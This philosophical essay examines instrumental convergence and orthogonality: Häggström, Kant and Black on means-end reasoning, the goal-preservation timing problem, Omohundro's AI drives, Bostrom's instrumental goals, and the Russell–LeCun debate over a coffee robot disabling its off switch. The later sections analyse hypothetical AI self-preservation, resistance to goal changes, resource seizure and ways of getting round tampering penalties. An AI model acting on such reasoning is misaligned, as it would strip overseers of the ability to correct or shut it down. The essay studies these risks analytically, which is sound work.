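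This objection conflicts with Pinker's. Pinker says goals lie outside intelligence, whereas Müller and Cannon say a general intelligence could examine and revise its goals. If they are right, premise 1 leaves out part of what intelligence is. They still warn that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage, and they add that they may have missed a sound version of the argument.

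Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that "intelligence" can have the same meaning in both premises, because all intelligence is instrumental. He says he would struggle to name any part of intelligence that does not serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goals, but he argues that it would rarely change them, because its present goals are the only standard it has for comparing goals. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider preserving ecosystems instead, but it would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips.

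He allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy the paperclip maker unless it changed its goal, and promise to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it did. The paperclip maker would accept. In Bostrom's other examples, an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its word so that others would trust it, or might have the final goal of becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

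Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. But if "utility" means success at its own goal, and killing all humans would not change how many games it wins, the claim is false and an intelligent machine would reject it.

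Häggström's reply refutes the charge that the argument needs two senses of intelligence. A machine that only looks for ways to win at Go still has a reason to look beyond the board, because someone reaching for the power switch affects whether it wins. It has no such reason to act on the thought that some things matter more than Go, because doing so would not help it win. So the two thoughts differ in a principled way, even if the machine can have both. Similarly, the general in Müller and Cannon's example gives up a battle to win the war but never asks whether the war is worth winning.

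Häggström's claim that all intelligence is instrumental is less secure. When people change what they want from life, he suggests, this may only show that they were confused about their final goals. Humeans argue in the same way when they suggest a hidden desire, and his suggestion is just as hard to test. He also admits to "a bit of circularity". The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a brilliant paperclip maker could not see that another goal was better. Häggström answered that such a machine would never have had paperclips as its final goal. But this answer assumes that a machine can have such a fixed final goal, which is part of what he is defending. He grants that most of his reasoning would fail if his "tall order" about moral truths were met.

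A further weakness is that he mostly reasons about a machine with one clear goal. A system with several vague, conflicting aims would have more to sort out, and reflection might change what it wanted even if there were no moral truths to discover. Häggström briefly considers a similar machine, whose goals shift until they settle at one of a limited number of stable points. The final goals would depend on the initial ones, and some outcomes could be much worse for people than others.

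Müller and Cannon's argument is reassuring only if a machine would reflect on its goal, replace it with one that was better for people, and do so before causing much harm. Their examples of human reflection show that people sometimes revise their goals for the better, but not that they do so in time. Until the machine changed its goal, it would keep acting on the old one and would have whatever reasons that goal gave it to gain resources or stay switched on.

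## How a goal and facts yield an instruction to act

A goal often gives an agent a reason to do something that isn't part of the goal. Someone who wants to become a lawyer in the United States has a reason to take the law school entrance test, even if she hates tests. The main reply to Pinker and LeCun relies on this step from a goal to a means. If the step implicitly derived an "ought" from facts alone, Hume's defenders could reject it.

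### Kant's hypothetical imperative

In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant called instructions of this sort *hypothetical imperatives*. They have the form "if you want E, do M" and apply only to agents with the relevant goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example "If you intend to go to law school, take the LSAT", the entrance test. This instruction doesn't apply to someone with no goal that taking the test would serve. A *categorical imperative* applies to people whatever their goals are. "If someone is drowning nearby, offer assistance" is categorical even though it begins with "if", because it applies even to a bystander who has no interest in saving anyone.

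Kant uses "want" to mean something closer to "intend". A person can coherently say she would like to own a BMW without intending to take a job that would pay for one. Kant says that a person who intends an end also wills the means that are "indispensably necessary" to it and within her power, so far as reason determines her actions. Later philosophers changed this to the means she *believes* necessary, because it isn't incoherent to neglect a means one has never heard of. The result is the *means-end principle*, that an agent with a goal takes the means it believes necessary or gives up the goal.

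The principle applies to bad goals as well as good ones. Kant's examples are a doctor who wants to cure a patient and a poisoner who wants to kill his victim. Either is incoherent if he refuses to intend the means he believes he needs.

### A chess move and the is-ought gap

The philosopher Max Black argued in *The Gap Between "Is" and "Should"* (1964) that reasoning of this kind derives a "should" from facts. Jedynak's *Artykuły o treści etycznej w «The Philosophical Review»* (1967), a Polish survey of the journal that published the article, gives Black's example. The chess champion Bobby Fischer wants to checkmate Mikhail Botvinnik. The only way to do it is to move the queen. Therefore Fischer should move the queen. Both premises state facts without using the word "should".

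Black thought many people reject such arguments because they believe a word can't appear in the conclusion of a valid argument unless it appears in a premise. He replied that this holds for syllogisms but not for all reasoning. For example, "a citizen is a person" implies that a married citizen is a married person, though the word "married" isn't in the premise.

That reply is correct, but whether Black derived an "ought" from an "is" depends on what "should" means in his conclusion. It may mean only that Fischer must move the queen to achieve his goal. In that case the conclusion follows, and it is one more fact about Fischer and the position on the board. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point about "good" in a lecture on ethics that Jedynak also describes. He said that a good chair serves certain purposes fixed in advance, and that such relative judgments can always be translated into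 descriptions. Under Russell's test, a sentence is normative if a change in the norms alone could change its truth. Black's conclusion, read this way, is not normative, because no change in the norms would alter which move gives mate.

"Should" may instead mean that Fischer ought, without qualification, to move the queen. Then the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the poisoner wants to kill his victim and can do so only by doubling the dose. It doesn't follow that he ought to double it. That conclusion requires another premise, such as "people ought to do whatever gets them what they want", which already contains an ought.

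Black may also have attacked the wrong claim. According to *On Hume's Is-Ought Thesis*, Black took Hume to hold that only statements of fact can follow from statements of fact. Hume is usually read as making the narrower claim that no *ethical* statement follows from factual ones. Advice about a queen is not an ethical statement, so the chess example would not refute the narrower claim even if Black were right about it.

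M. F. Cohen objected in 1965 that Black's conclusion can't follow from anything. He said a should-sentence gives advice or encouragement and is neither true nor false, so it can't be the conclusion of an argument that leads from truths to a truth. This seems too strong, because "If you want to be in Leeds by noon, you should take the 9.15" is false if the 9.15 goes to Cardiff.

The chess inference works because one of its premises states a goal. Without the premise about what Fischer wants, the only premise left is that moving the queen gives mate. That is equally true for a father who is trying to lose to his small daughter, but he has a reason to leave the queen where it is.

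It also matters who has the goal. A spectator can know that Fischer wants to win, see the winning move and agree that he should play it, without feeling any urge to make the move herself. She has a belief about his goal but does not have the goal herself. An AI system that knew everything about what people want would be in the same position unless it also had a goal of its own. So the step from goals to means does not refute premise 2 of the original argument, because the goal still does not come from knowledge or reasoning.

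### A theorem prover with 10,000 hours

Suppose a university runs an AI system that proves theorems. The system has 10,000 hours of computer time and knows of a way to get more. Each proof takes exactly 1,000 hours. Suppose also that there are four versions of this system, which are equally intelligent and know the same facts but have different goals.

| Goal | Theorems proved with 10,000 hours | Theorems proved with 1,000 extra hours | Reason to obtain more hours? |
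|---|---|---|---|
| Prove as many theorems as possible | 10 | 11 | Yes |
| Prove these ten theorems | 10 | 10 | No |
| Prove as many theorems as the allotted hours allow | 10 | 10 | No |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | No |

Only the system whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible has a use for the extra hours. Its programmers gave it that goal and did not mention computer time. It seeks the extra hours because of that goal and the fact that proofs take time.

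Assuming every proof takes 1,000 hours, the system with ten theorems to prove has exactly the hours it needs. If a proof might take longer, spare hours would make the system more likely to finish all ten, so it would have a reason to obtain some. The spare hours would stop being useful once it was certain to finish all ten, but the system whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible could always use another 1,000 hours.

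The third goal refers to the hours that the university allotted, so taking other hours for itself would not help the system achieve it. But if the system understood the goal as proving as many theorems as possible in allotted hours, it would have a reason to persuade the university to allot more. To remove that reason, the programmers would have to word the goal so that the allotment is fixed at the 10,000 hours granted at the start.

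The system without a goal also knows that 1,000 more hours would yield another theorem, but it does not act on this knowledge, as the Humean theory of motivation predicts.

### Means that help without being necessary

Kant's principle covers only means that the agent believes are necessary. Extra hours may not be necessary for an eleventh theorem, since the system might find shorter proofs instead. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman intends to go to Alaska and knows that a plane would take her there. She can refuse to fly without being incoherent, because she may prefer to go by sea.

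The main reply therefore needs the looser principle that a goal gives an agent some reason to do whatever would help reach it. Philosophers disagree about what counts as helping. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. He examines accounts that define promotion by probability and by fit, and argues that neither kind supports the frightening conclusions people have drawn.

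Even without a full account, there are clear cases in which a reason for an end does not simply carry over to a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several:

- A woman ought to take a job in Alaska, but a flight there costs more than she would earn. She should take the free passage on a merchant ship.
- Kenny has reason to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf would be a way to make the bread, but it would use up the flour for the cake.
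- Professor Procrastinate has reason to review a book, and he can't do so unless he accepts the commission. But he almost never finishes reviews, so he has less reason to accept than a more reliable colleague would have.
- A doctor is certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve his pain. A second drug would cancel the first, combine with it and then relieve the same pain. She has no reason to add it.

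All four cases apply to the theorem prover. It has no reason to spend 1,000 hours to gain 1,000 hours. Spending its entire budget on a campaign for more time would leave none of that budget for proving theorems. A request that the university is almost sure to refuse is worth little effort, and hours the prover would not use are worth no effort. So even an agent that wants as many theorems as possible will gather resources only when it expects to end up with more theorems as a result.

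### Two readings of the means-end principle

Philosophers read the means-end principle in two ways. Write *E* for "you have the end", *M* for "you take the means" and *O* for "it ought to be the case that". The narrow reading and the wide reading are then:

$$\text{Narrow: } E \rightarrow O(M) \qquad\qquad \text{Wide: } O(M \text{ or not-}E)$$

The narrow reading is "if you have the end, you ought to take the means", and the wide reading is "you ought either to take the means or to drop the end". They differ only in where the "ought" is placed, but their consequences are very different.

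Imagine a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes he can do so only by killing his rival. On the narrow reading, we add the fact that he intends to stay in power and conclude that he ought to kill his rival. He would then have created an obligation to commit murder merely by forming an intention. Kant could hardly accept this, because reason would be commanding a murder that the moral law forbids.

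On the wide reading, it follows only that the ruler ought either to kill his rival or to give up the intention to stay in power. Even if he still has that intention, it doesn't follow that he ought to kill, because he can still give it up. Similarly, a café may require people on its terrace to order something or leave. A man who sits there without ordering is breaking the rule, but he doesn't have to order, because he can still leave. The wide reading therefore never implies that someone ought unconditionally to take the means to their goal.

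Rippon, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, sees another advantage in the principle, because it can explain what is rational about reasoning well towards a bad end, which he calls "the rationality of cleverness". A poisoner who measures the dose carefully reasons better than one who guesses, even though neither should poison anyone. This would be hard to explain if we avoided the ruler's supposed obligation by saying instead that people have reason to take the means only to ends they should have.

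The wide reading has a problem when the agent can't drop the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* supposes that the ruler can't change either his intention or his belief about what it requires. He can then obey the principle only by killing. If we also accept that people ought to take any necessary means to what they ought to do, it seems to follow that he ought to kill. This matters for machines because engineers might give a system a goal it can't change.

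Michael Bratman answers that we have reason to be coherent only because we have reason to govern ourselves. Someone who can't revise an end is not governing himself in that matter, so he has no such reason to be coherent about it. John Brunero objects that the ruler might not know that his intention is fixed. He could reflect carefully and decide to go ahead, which looks like self-government. A simpler reply is to deny that "ought" always passes from an end to its necessary means. The ruler's case is a good reason to deny it, because his fixed goal helps to explain a murder but does nothing to justify it.

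Critics also complain that the wide reading treats unlike responses alike. Strictly, it offers a third option of dropping the belief that the means is necessary. If the ruler talked himself into believing, against the evidence, that his rival was harmless, he would satisfy the principle by wishful thinking. Even giving up the throne may seem more like escaping the principle than obeying it.

### The timing problem

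On the wide reading, a theorem prover that needed more hours to get an eleventh theorem would violate no requirement if it stopped wanting the theorem. This matters for one of the standard instrumental goals, keeping one's final goals unchanged. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them. He allows some exceptions, such as an agent that might delete part of a goal because that part takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never affect a decision.

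Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that means-end reasoning does not require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to an end, from *ends-rationality*, choosing ends for good reasons. The prediction that very different agents will seek the same means relies only on means-rationality. Dropping a goal, they argue, is not a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

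Suppose the theorem prover has its goal on Monday, deletes it that night and does nothing on Tuesday. By the time it should be proving theorems, it no longer has the goal. Southan and his co-authors conclude that it never has the goal while failing to take a means that the goal requires, so abandoning the goal is not a mistake in means-end reasoning. They do not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it.

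The obvious objection is that the system makes its mistake on Monday night, when it still wants theorems and deletes the goal knowing that this will prevent them. Keeping the goal was necessary for proving anything on Tuesday, so by deleting it the system failed to take a necessary means. Southan and his co-authors reply that an agent does normally go wrong if it ensures that it will lack the means it needs later. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the failure then comes only after the goal has gone. Their critics answer that the irrationality lies in rejecting the means, no matter when the resulting failure occurs.

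The critics seem to be right about an agent that chooses by comparing results. Such an agent could lose Tuesday's ten theorems either by deleting its goal or by smashing the computer. If it judges results by counting theorems, the two actions are equal, so it has no basis for treating one as a mistake and the other as harmless.

But an agent could evaluate the future differently. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, and let $U$ be a score for how well that state satisfies a goal. Two possible ways of scoring a plan are:

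$$\sum_t U_{\text{Monday}}(s_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t U_t(s_t)$$

The sum on the left scores every later day by the goal the system has on Monday. Keeping that goal yields ten theorems and deleting it yields none, so the system keeps it. The sum on the right scores each day by whatever goal the system will have on that day, so the system has no reason to protect its present goal and may have a reason to swap it for an easier one, such as leaving the computer idle. A system that looked no further ahead than Monday evening would be indifferent between keeping its goal and deleting it.

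Some critics say that a goal must work like the sum on the left or it is not a goal. They argue that a man who says his goal is to finish a report, but doesn't mind whether he will still care about it tomorrow, can't want very much to finish it. Southan answers that a goal is any end an agent pursues for its own sake, and that a superintelligence might hold its ends in unfamiliar ways. He grants that there may be other reasons to expect AI systems to protect their goals, such as that they resemble humans, who often do. A prediction based on those reasons would cover fewer kinds of machine than Bostrom intended.

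The timing problem is therefore a reason to check how a particular system evaluates its future before predicting that it will guard its goals. It is a weaker objection to the prediction about resources, because the theorem prover can use the extra hours as long as it keeps its goal.

### From knowing the means to taking it

The philosopher John Broome imagines a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that the only escape is through the open window. He sits on the windowsill singing happily until the fire kills him. He has the goal and the relevant facts, and draws the right conclusion from them, but he doesn't jump. Black also accepted a gap between theory and practice. He thought that facts could establish what someone should do, but that only that person could go from there to doing it.

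Hume has little to say against the man on the windowsill. He allows that a desire can be called unreasonable when it depends on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't achieve the end, but he adds that, strictly speaking, the belief is then at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a driver who wants to get to Memphis and stays on the wrong highway. Hume would call the driver's belief about the road unreasonable, but not his intention to stay on it. The man on the windowsill has no false beliefs, so Hume would have to say either that the case is impossible or that nothing irrational has happened.

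For this reason many philosophers think that Hume recognised no requirements on action, not even the requirement to take the means to one's ends. If they are right, a strict follower of Hume can't say that a machine with a goal *ought* to gather resources. But Hume does say that when people expect pleasure or pain from something, they come to want or avoid its causes as well. This is a claim about what happens in the mind, and it can be true whether or not anyone ought to take the means to their ends.

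In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) looks for the missing requirement in what it means to have an end. On her account, to will an end is to commit oneself to bringing it about and so "to give oneself a law". A person who then refuses the means breaks a law she has given herself. Korsgaard allows that someone can will an end and still not take the means. Otherwise the man on the windowsill would be impossible, and there would be no point in giving people instructions, since they could not fail to follow them.

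She also argues that if timidity, idleness or depression always diverted me from my ends, I would never really will anything. One desire after another would move me, and in that case, she writes, "I, considered as an agent, do not exist".

Wallace (2001) objects in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* that an account like Korsgaard's can't make sense of people who act against their own judgment. A smoker who has decided she shouldn't smoke may still intend to have a cigarette and go looking for a lighter. She is reasoning well about means, but it is odd to say she has made smoking a law for herself. The argument about agency also proves less than Korsgaard wants, because someone who occasionally ignores a necessary means is still an agent.

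Her argument about agency applies to machines in one respect. If a theorem prover never did anything to get theorems proved, however easy that was, we would have no reason to say it wanted them proved, even in the thin sense in which a thermostat wants to keep a room warm.

James Dreier approaches the problem through a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Achilles shows a Tortoise two premises, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing. The Tortoise accepts both but asks why he must accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts this too and asks again. Achilles can keep adding premises forever without success, because the Tortoise won't draw the inference from the premises he accepts.

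Someone might have an end, believe that a certain means is necessary to it, and still do nothing. Giving him the further end of taking the means to his ends wouldn't help, because he wouldn't act on it any more than he acts on the ends he already has. Dreier infers that nobody can give reasons to a person who refuses to connect ends with means, and claims that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

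The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Even if a person must be able to reason about means before she can respond to any reason, some of her reasons, such as a reason to rescue a drowning stranger, may not depend on her ends. Engineers can still learn from the puzzle. If they store the sentence "take the means to your goals" in a system's memory, the system might do nothing with it, so they have to build a procedure that turns goals and predictions into actions.

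### Predicting a machine that compares results

Once a system has such a procedure, nobody needs to settle whether it *ought* to take the means in order to predict what it will do. A simple version of the procedure has four steps. The system lists the actions open to it, predicts the possible results of each, scores those results by its goal and carries out the action with the highest average score. In symbols, it chooses

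$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

where $a$ is an action, $s$ is a possible result, $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability of that result if the system takes the action, and $U(s)$ is the score. The expression "arg max" means "the action for which the following sum is largest".

Suppose the theorem prover can start work at once or ask for more hours first. Asking has no downside and has an even chance of bringing in 2,000 hours. If the system's goal is to prove as many theorems as possible, starting at once scores 10. Asking scores 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10, which is 11, so it asks. If its goal is to prove ten particular theorems, both actions score 10, and the calculation gives no reason to ask. If it has no goal, it has no scores to compare.

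This calculation contains no "ought", so philosophers should make the same prediction about the machine whether they think the means-end principle is binding or an illusion. Bostrom gives this as a reason for his definition of intelligence. He says a system can fall short of a demanding standard of rationality and still have a powerful influence on the world.

The prediction depends on the assumption that the system compares results in this way. A chatbot may instead answer from something more like habit. A system may never consider asking for more hours, or training may have made it strongly averse to asking. A machine could even behave like the man on the windowsill. Bostrom expects systems to overlook useful means less often as they improve, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. If he is right, intelligence makes a system better at finding ways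 to obtain computer time, even though it does not give the system the goal of proving theorems.

LeCun's preferred design searches for actions that lead to a target state, so it fits the assumption closely. If the target were to prove as many theorems as possible, and the search included requests for computer time, the system would ask for the extra hours.

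## Power as a means to most ends

The theorem prover's only use for extra computer hours was to prove more theorems. People often want power in the same way, as a means to other ends. Philosophers noticed this long before computers existed, among them Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher on whom Pinker draws.

### Power after power

In *Of the Difference of Manners*, the eleventh chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes says that everyone has a restless desire for "power after power", which ends only when they die. He attributes this desire to insecurity. A man content with moderate power may still seek more because he can't otherwise be sure of keeping what he has. Similarly, a farmer might dig a second well in case the first runs dry. Kings, who have the most power, secure it with laws at home and wars abroad. Hobbes says that once their power is secure, they pursue other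 things, such as fame from new conquests, sensual pleasure, or admiration for some skill.

Hobbes also describes people who serve their ends by submitting to someone else's power. Those who want ease, or knowledge and the arts of peace, are inclined to obey a common ruler because they want leisure and need protection they can't provide themselves. A machine that relied on a university for electricity and repairs might likewise do best by obeying the university, at least while it had no better way to get them.

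John Rawls used a related idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what they would want from life. They would compare sets of rules by the share of *primary goods* they could expect under each, meaning things it is rational to want whatever else one wants. These include rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Rawls counted health and intelligence as natural primary goods. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be a violinist or a missionary can still expect to want money and freedom of movement.

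In the second edition, Rawls tied the list to what citizens need as free people and members of society. This narrower claim is easier to defend, because a hermit who has vowed poverty has no use for income and is a counterexample to the broader one. The change also shows that what counts as useful for nearly any goal depends on who has the goals and the world they live in. For example, self-respect is an important item on Rawls's list, but a chess computer would have no use for it.

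### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would develop certain "drives". He listed these drives and defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

His example is a robot whose goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, works through what follows:

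- If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent this. If it expects an engineer to keep trying, it has a reason to stop him permanently, since nothing in a goal about chess counts against murder.
- Computing power would help it play better, and so would money for chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.
- If someone changed its goal to include draughts, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to resist the change.
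- A better search algorithm would help in every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself, and to do so early.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) condenses each drive into an instruction such as "if your goal is good chess and resources help, get resources". These are hypothetical imperatives, so they need no premise about what anyone ought to want. He grants that they fail for a few "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off.

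The argument assumes that the robot chooses by comparing expected results. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defends this assumption with the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She could drive in circles until her money ran out without being better off by her own standards. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, which puts pressure on people and animals to lose them. Omohundro expects a machine that can redesign itself to also remove weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, provided this doesn't take too many resources.

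Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) takes Omohundro's paper to be about AI systems "of the kind we already have". If it is, an ordinary chess program is a poor example, because the program only chooses among moves on a board, and none of those moves can stop someone from unplugging it. In his talk, Omohundro did include the systems that other speakers at the conference had described, but only after they had become powerful by learning and improving themselves.

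A more serious problem is Omohundro's claim that the robot "will become a killer". The robot's goal doesn't forbid murder, but that shows only that murder is among its options. Whether it is the best option depends on what else the robot could do and how a failed attempt would affect its chess.

### Bostrom's list

Bostrom states the idea more cautiously in his 2012 paper. He argues that some instrumental goals would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, he points out, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He lists five such instrumental goals and qualifies each one.

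The first is *self-preservation*. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent continues to exist. This does not apply to an agent that can no longer affect whether its goal is achieved, and it may not apply to a particular copy of a program. If a duplicate with the same goal remains, deleting the original does little harm to that goal.

For this reason Bostrom regards the second item, *goal-content integrity*, or keeping one's final goals unchanged, as in a sense more fundamental than survival. The timing problem is one difficulty. Another, which Bostrom points out, is that people sometimes change their own goals knowingly, as when a couple who don't much like children decide to have one and expect to love it for its own sake.

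*Cognitive enhancement*, the third, means becoming more rational or better informed. Better decisions generally bring an agent closer to its goals, but only some improvements are worth the effort. Someone who never bets loses little by having inconsistent beliefs about odds, which weakens Omohundro's argument that machines would remove all their irrationalities. An agent that can consult a reliable expert may not need to acquire the expertise. Bostrom's best example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it attaches itself permanently to a suitable rock, then digests part of its brain because it has less need for it.

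The fourth is *technological perfection*, which for Bostrom means finding more efficient ways to turn what one has into what one wants. An agent has to weigh the benefits of a new technology against the resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it and fit it in with existing equipment. It also matters whose goals the technology serves. Mechanised looms made cloth more cheaply, but handloom weavers who expected to lose their livelihoods may have had good reason to oppose them.

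The last item is *resource acquisition*. With advanced enough technology, matter and energy can become computers, backup systems, defences or almost anything else, so they are useful for almost any goal. Even an agent whose goals concerned only one planet could use resources from elsewhere to protect it. Bostrom argues that an agent able to build a self-copying spacecraft would need to spend little to get these resources, because it would have to launch only one. For an agent without such technology, expansion may use more resources than it brings in. A latecomer may find that competitors have already taken everything within reach.

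So each item gives an agent a reason that costs or circumstances can outweigh. Bostrom's most dramatic predictions, such as the colonisation of much of the universe, are about a superintelligent agent that faces no serious opposition. He says that when agents are unsure whether they have powerful rivals, their reasons are complicated in ways nobody fully understands. He also does not measure how wide his "wide range" of goals is, a question that later theorems address.

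### The coffee robot

In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the simpler example of a robot whose sole instruction is to fetch coffee. He argued that it would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee if it is "dead". This drive to survive would be neither innate nor put there by people.

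Three years later, Russell put the case to LeCun in a Facebook thread, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. LeCun had posted the article he wrote with Zador, and a commenter objected that power and survival are useful for almost any ultimate goal. Russell then described a small *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, each action leads to new situations with known probabilities, and some outcomes earn a reward. The only reward here is for fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If there is any chance that the human will interfere, the best plan includes pressing the button, even though the model contains no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power.

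Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, asked him to respond. LeCun gave five answers:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and people can turn it off.
2. Only unbelievably stupid people would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. Competent designers would have a way to add terms when they saw unexpected bad behaviour, much as education and laws add to the motives evolution gave humans.
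4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs make it vulnerable to attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one.
5. A second machine designed only to neutralise the first would always win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

None of these answers contradicts the claim that a robot with a goal and no safeguards would have a reason to protect itself. The first depends on that claim, since an instinct can disappear when the coffee arrives only if the robot had it until then. The other four are ways to outweigh the reason, or to correct or defeat the robot. LeCun wrote that he understood instrumental convergence, but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build super-intelligent machines gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

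This is a retreat from his article with Zador, where the reason for calm was that nobody needs to build a drive for dominance into a machine. On that view, an engineer who gives no thought to power will build a machine that doesn't seek it. But if the reason for calm is safeguards, that engineer is a worry, because he or she might not build them.

Zador argued that killing all humans would almost never be a robot's best strategy. Killing people is risky, he said, because others would retaliate or build well-armed robots to protect humans. An omnipotent robot would not face this risk, but it would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch.

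Russell answered that pressing the button is the best plan in the model he had defined, and that Zador had changed the model. He added that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. Zador had a good objection to predictions of murder, including Omohundro's. But a forcefield around the switch would guarantee that the robot keeps running, which is a form of power, and Zador's imagined robot would build it without any will to dominate.

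LeCun then compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people. He agreed that this is true, but asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. Francesca Rossi, another participant, similarly asked why people would build machines that did not share their values. Russell replied that people do this "all the time", because the standard method in AI is to give a machine a fixed objective and assume it is right. His examples included social media systems that maximise clicks. Richard Mallah added that there are too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough.

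Bengio summarised the dispute as whether people can deal with *value misalignment*, the gap between a machine's objective and what people want. He thought it unclear whether they could do so with certainty, but reasonable to expect that they would be able to in future. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was not, given the stakes. Bengio also worried that a single greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous system even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one.

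After the summary, LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun thought the episode was unremarkable because people had noticed the side effects and corrected them. He suggested that they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system whose objective was bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable". Omohundro and Bostrom would say that the "somehow" needs no special explanation, because a system that judges outcomes by its current objective has a reason to stop people from changing that objective.

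### The price of the off switch

A little arithmetic shows where the participants disagreed. Let $V$ be the value of the coffee in the robot's objective, and $p$ the chance that someone will switch the robot off before it delivers. If the robot disables the switch, it still has a chance $r$ of failing, perhaps because people retaliate. The designers may also have included a penalty $c$ for tampering with the switch. The robot's expected scores are:

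$$\text{Leave the switch: } (1-p)V \qquad\qquad \text{Disable it: } (1-r)V - c$$

The robot disables the switch if the second score is higher, which happens when $rV + c < pV$. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is 2 percent, the robot disables the switch only when $r + c$ is below 0.02.

| Case | $V$ | $r$ | $c$ | Score if it leaves the switch | Score if it disables the switch | Choice |
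|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk and no penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 1 | Disable |
| Risk of retaliation | 1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.97 | Leave |
| Penalty for tampering | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.95 | Leave |
| Same penalty, more valuable task | 100 | 0 | 0.05 | 98 | 99.95 | Disable |

Russell's model is the first case, in which any nonzero chance of being switched off is enough to give the robot a reason to prevent it. Zador argued that $r$ is large in the real world, and LeCun argued that sensible designers would include $c$. Both can be right about a particular robot without refuting Russell, who set $r$ and $c$ to zero to show where the reason comes from.

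In the last case, the task is worth 100 times as much, so the penalty that worked before is far too small. It would have to be more than 2. Designers who knew how valuable every task would be could choose a large enough penalty. With a 2 percent chance of a switch-off, for example, a penalty of 10 is enough for any task worth less than 500. But if the objective is open-ended, like making as much money as possible, $V$ may have no limit, and then no fixed penalty would always be enough. In his second answer, LeCun recognises that open-ended objectives need special care.

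Even a very large penalty covers only the behaviour that the designers thought of. A robot that is not allowed to touch its switch could lock the kitchen door or persuade its owner to go out for the morning. Omohundro describes the same problem with machines that rewrite themselves. If designers gave a machine an aversion to changing its own code, it might build a second machine to run the changed code.

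Still, Omohundro and LeCun are closer than their tone suggests. Both think machines need safeguards, but they disagree about how difficult those are to build. LeCun wants safeguard terms in the objective, and Omohundro recommends "prosocial terms", along with laws and enforcement for machines. In 2016 Omohundro wrote that he had seen no evidence that giving machines suitable goals was extremely hard, though he warned that simple proposals tend to bring the same behaviour back in a more complicated form.

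In 2016, Russell proposed making the robot uncertain about what people want. Suppose it believes that its owner will press the switch only if fetching the coffee would do harm worth 3, say by scalding a child, and that the chance of this is again 2 percent. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it scores 0.98 on average, as before. If it disables the switch, it delivers the coffee even when this does harm, and averages 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 3, or 0.92. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, provided it trusts the owner's judgment. If people pressed the switch at random, a press would not be evidence of harm.

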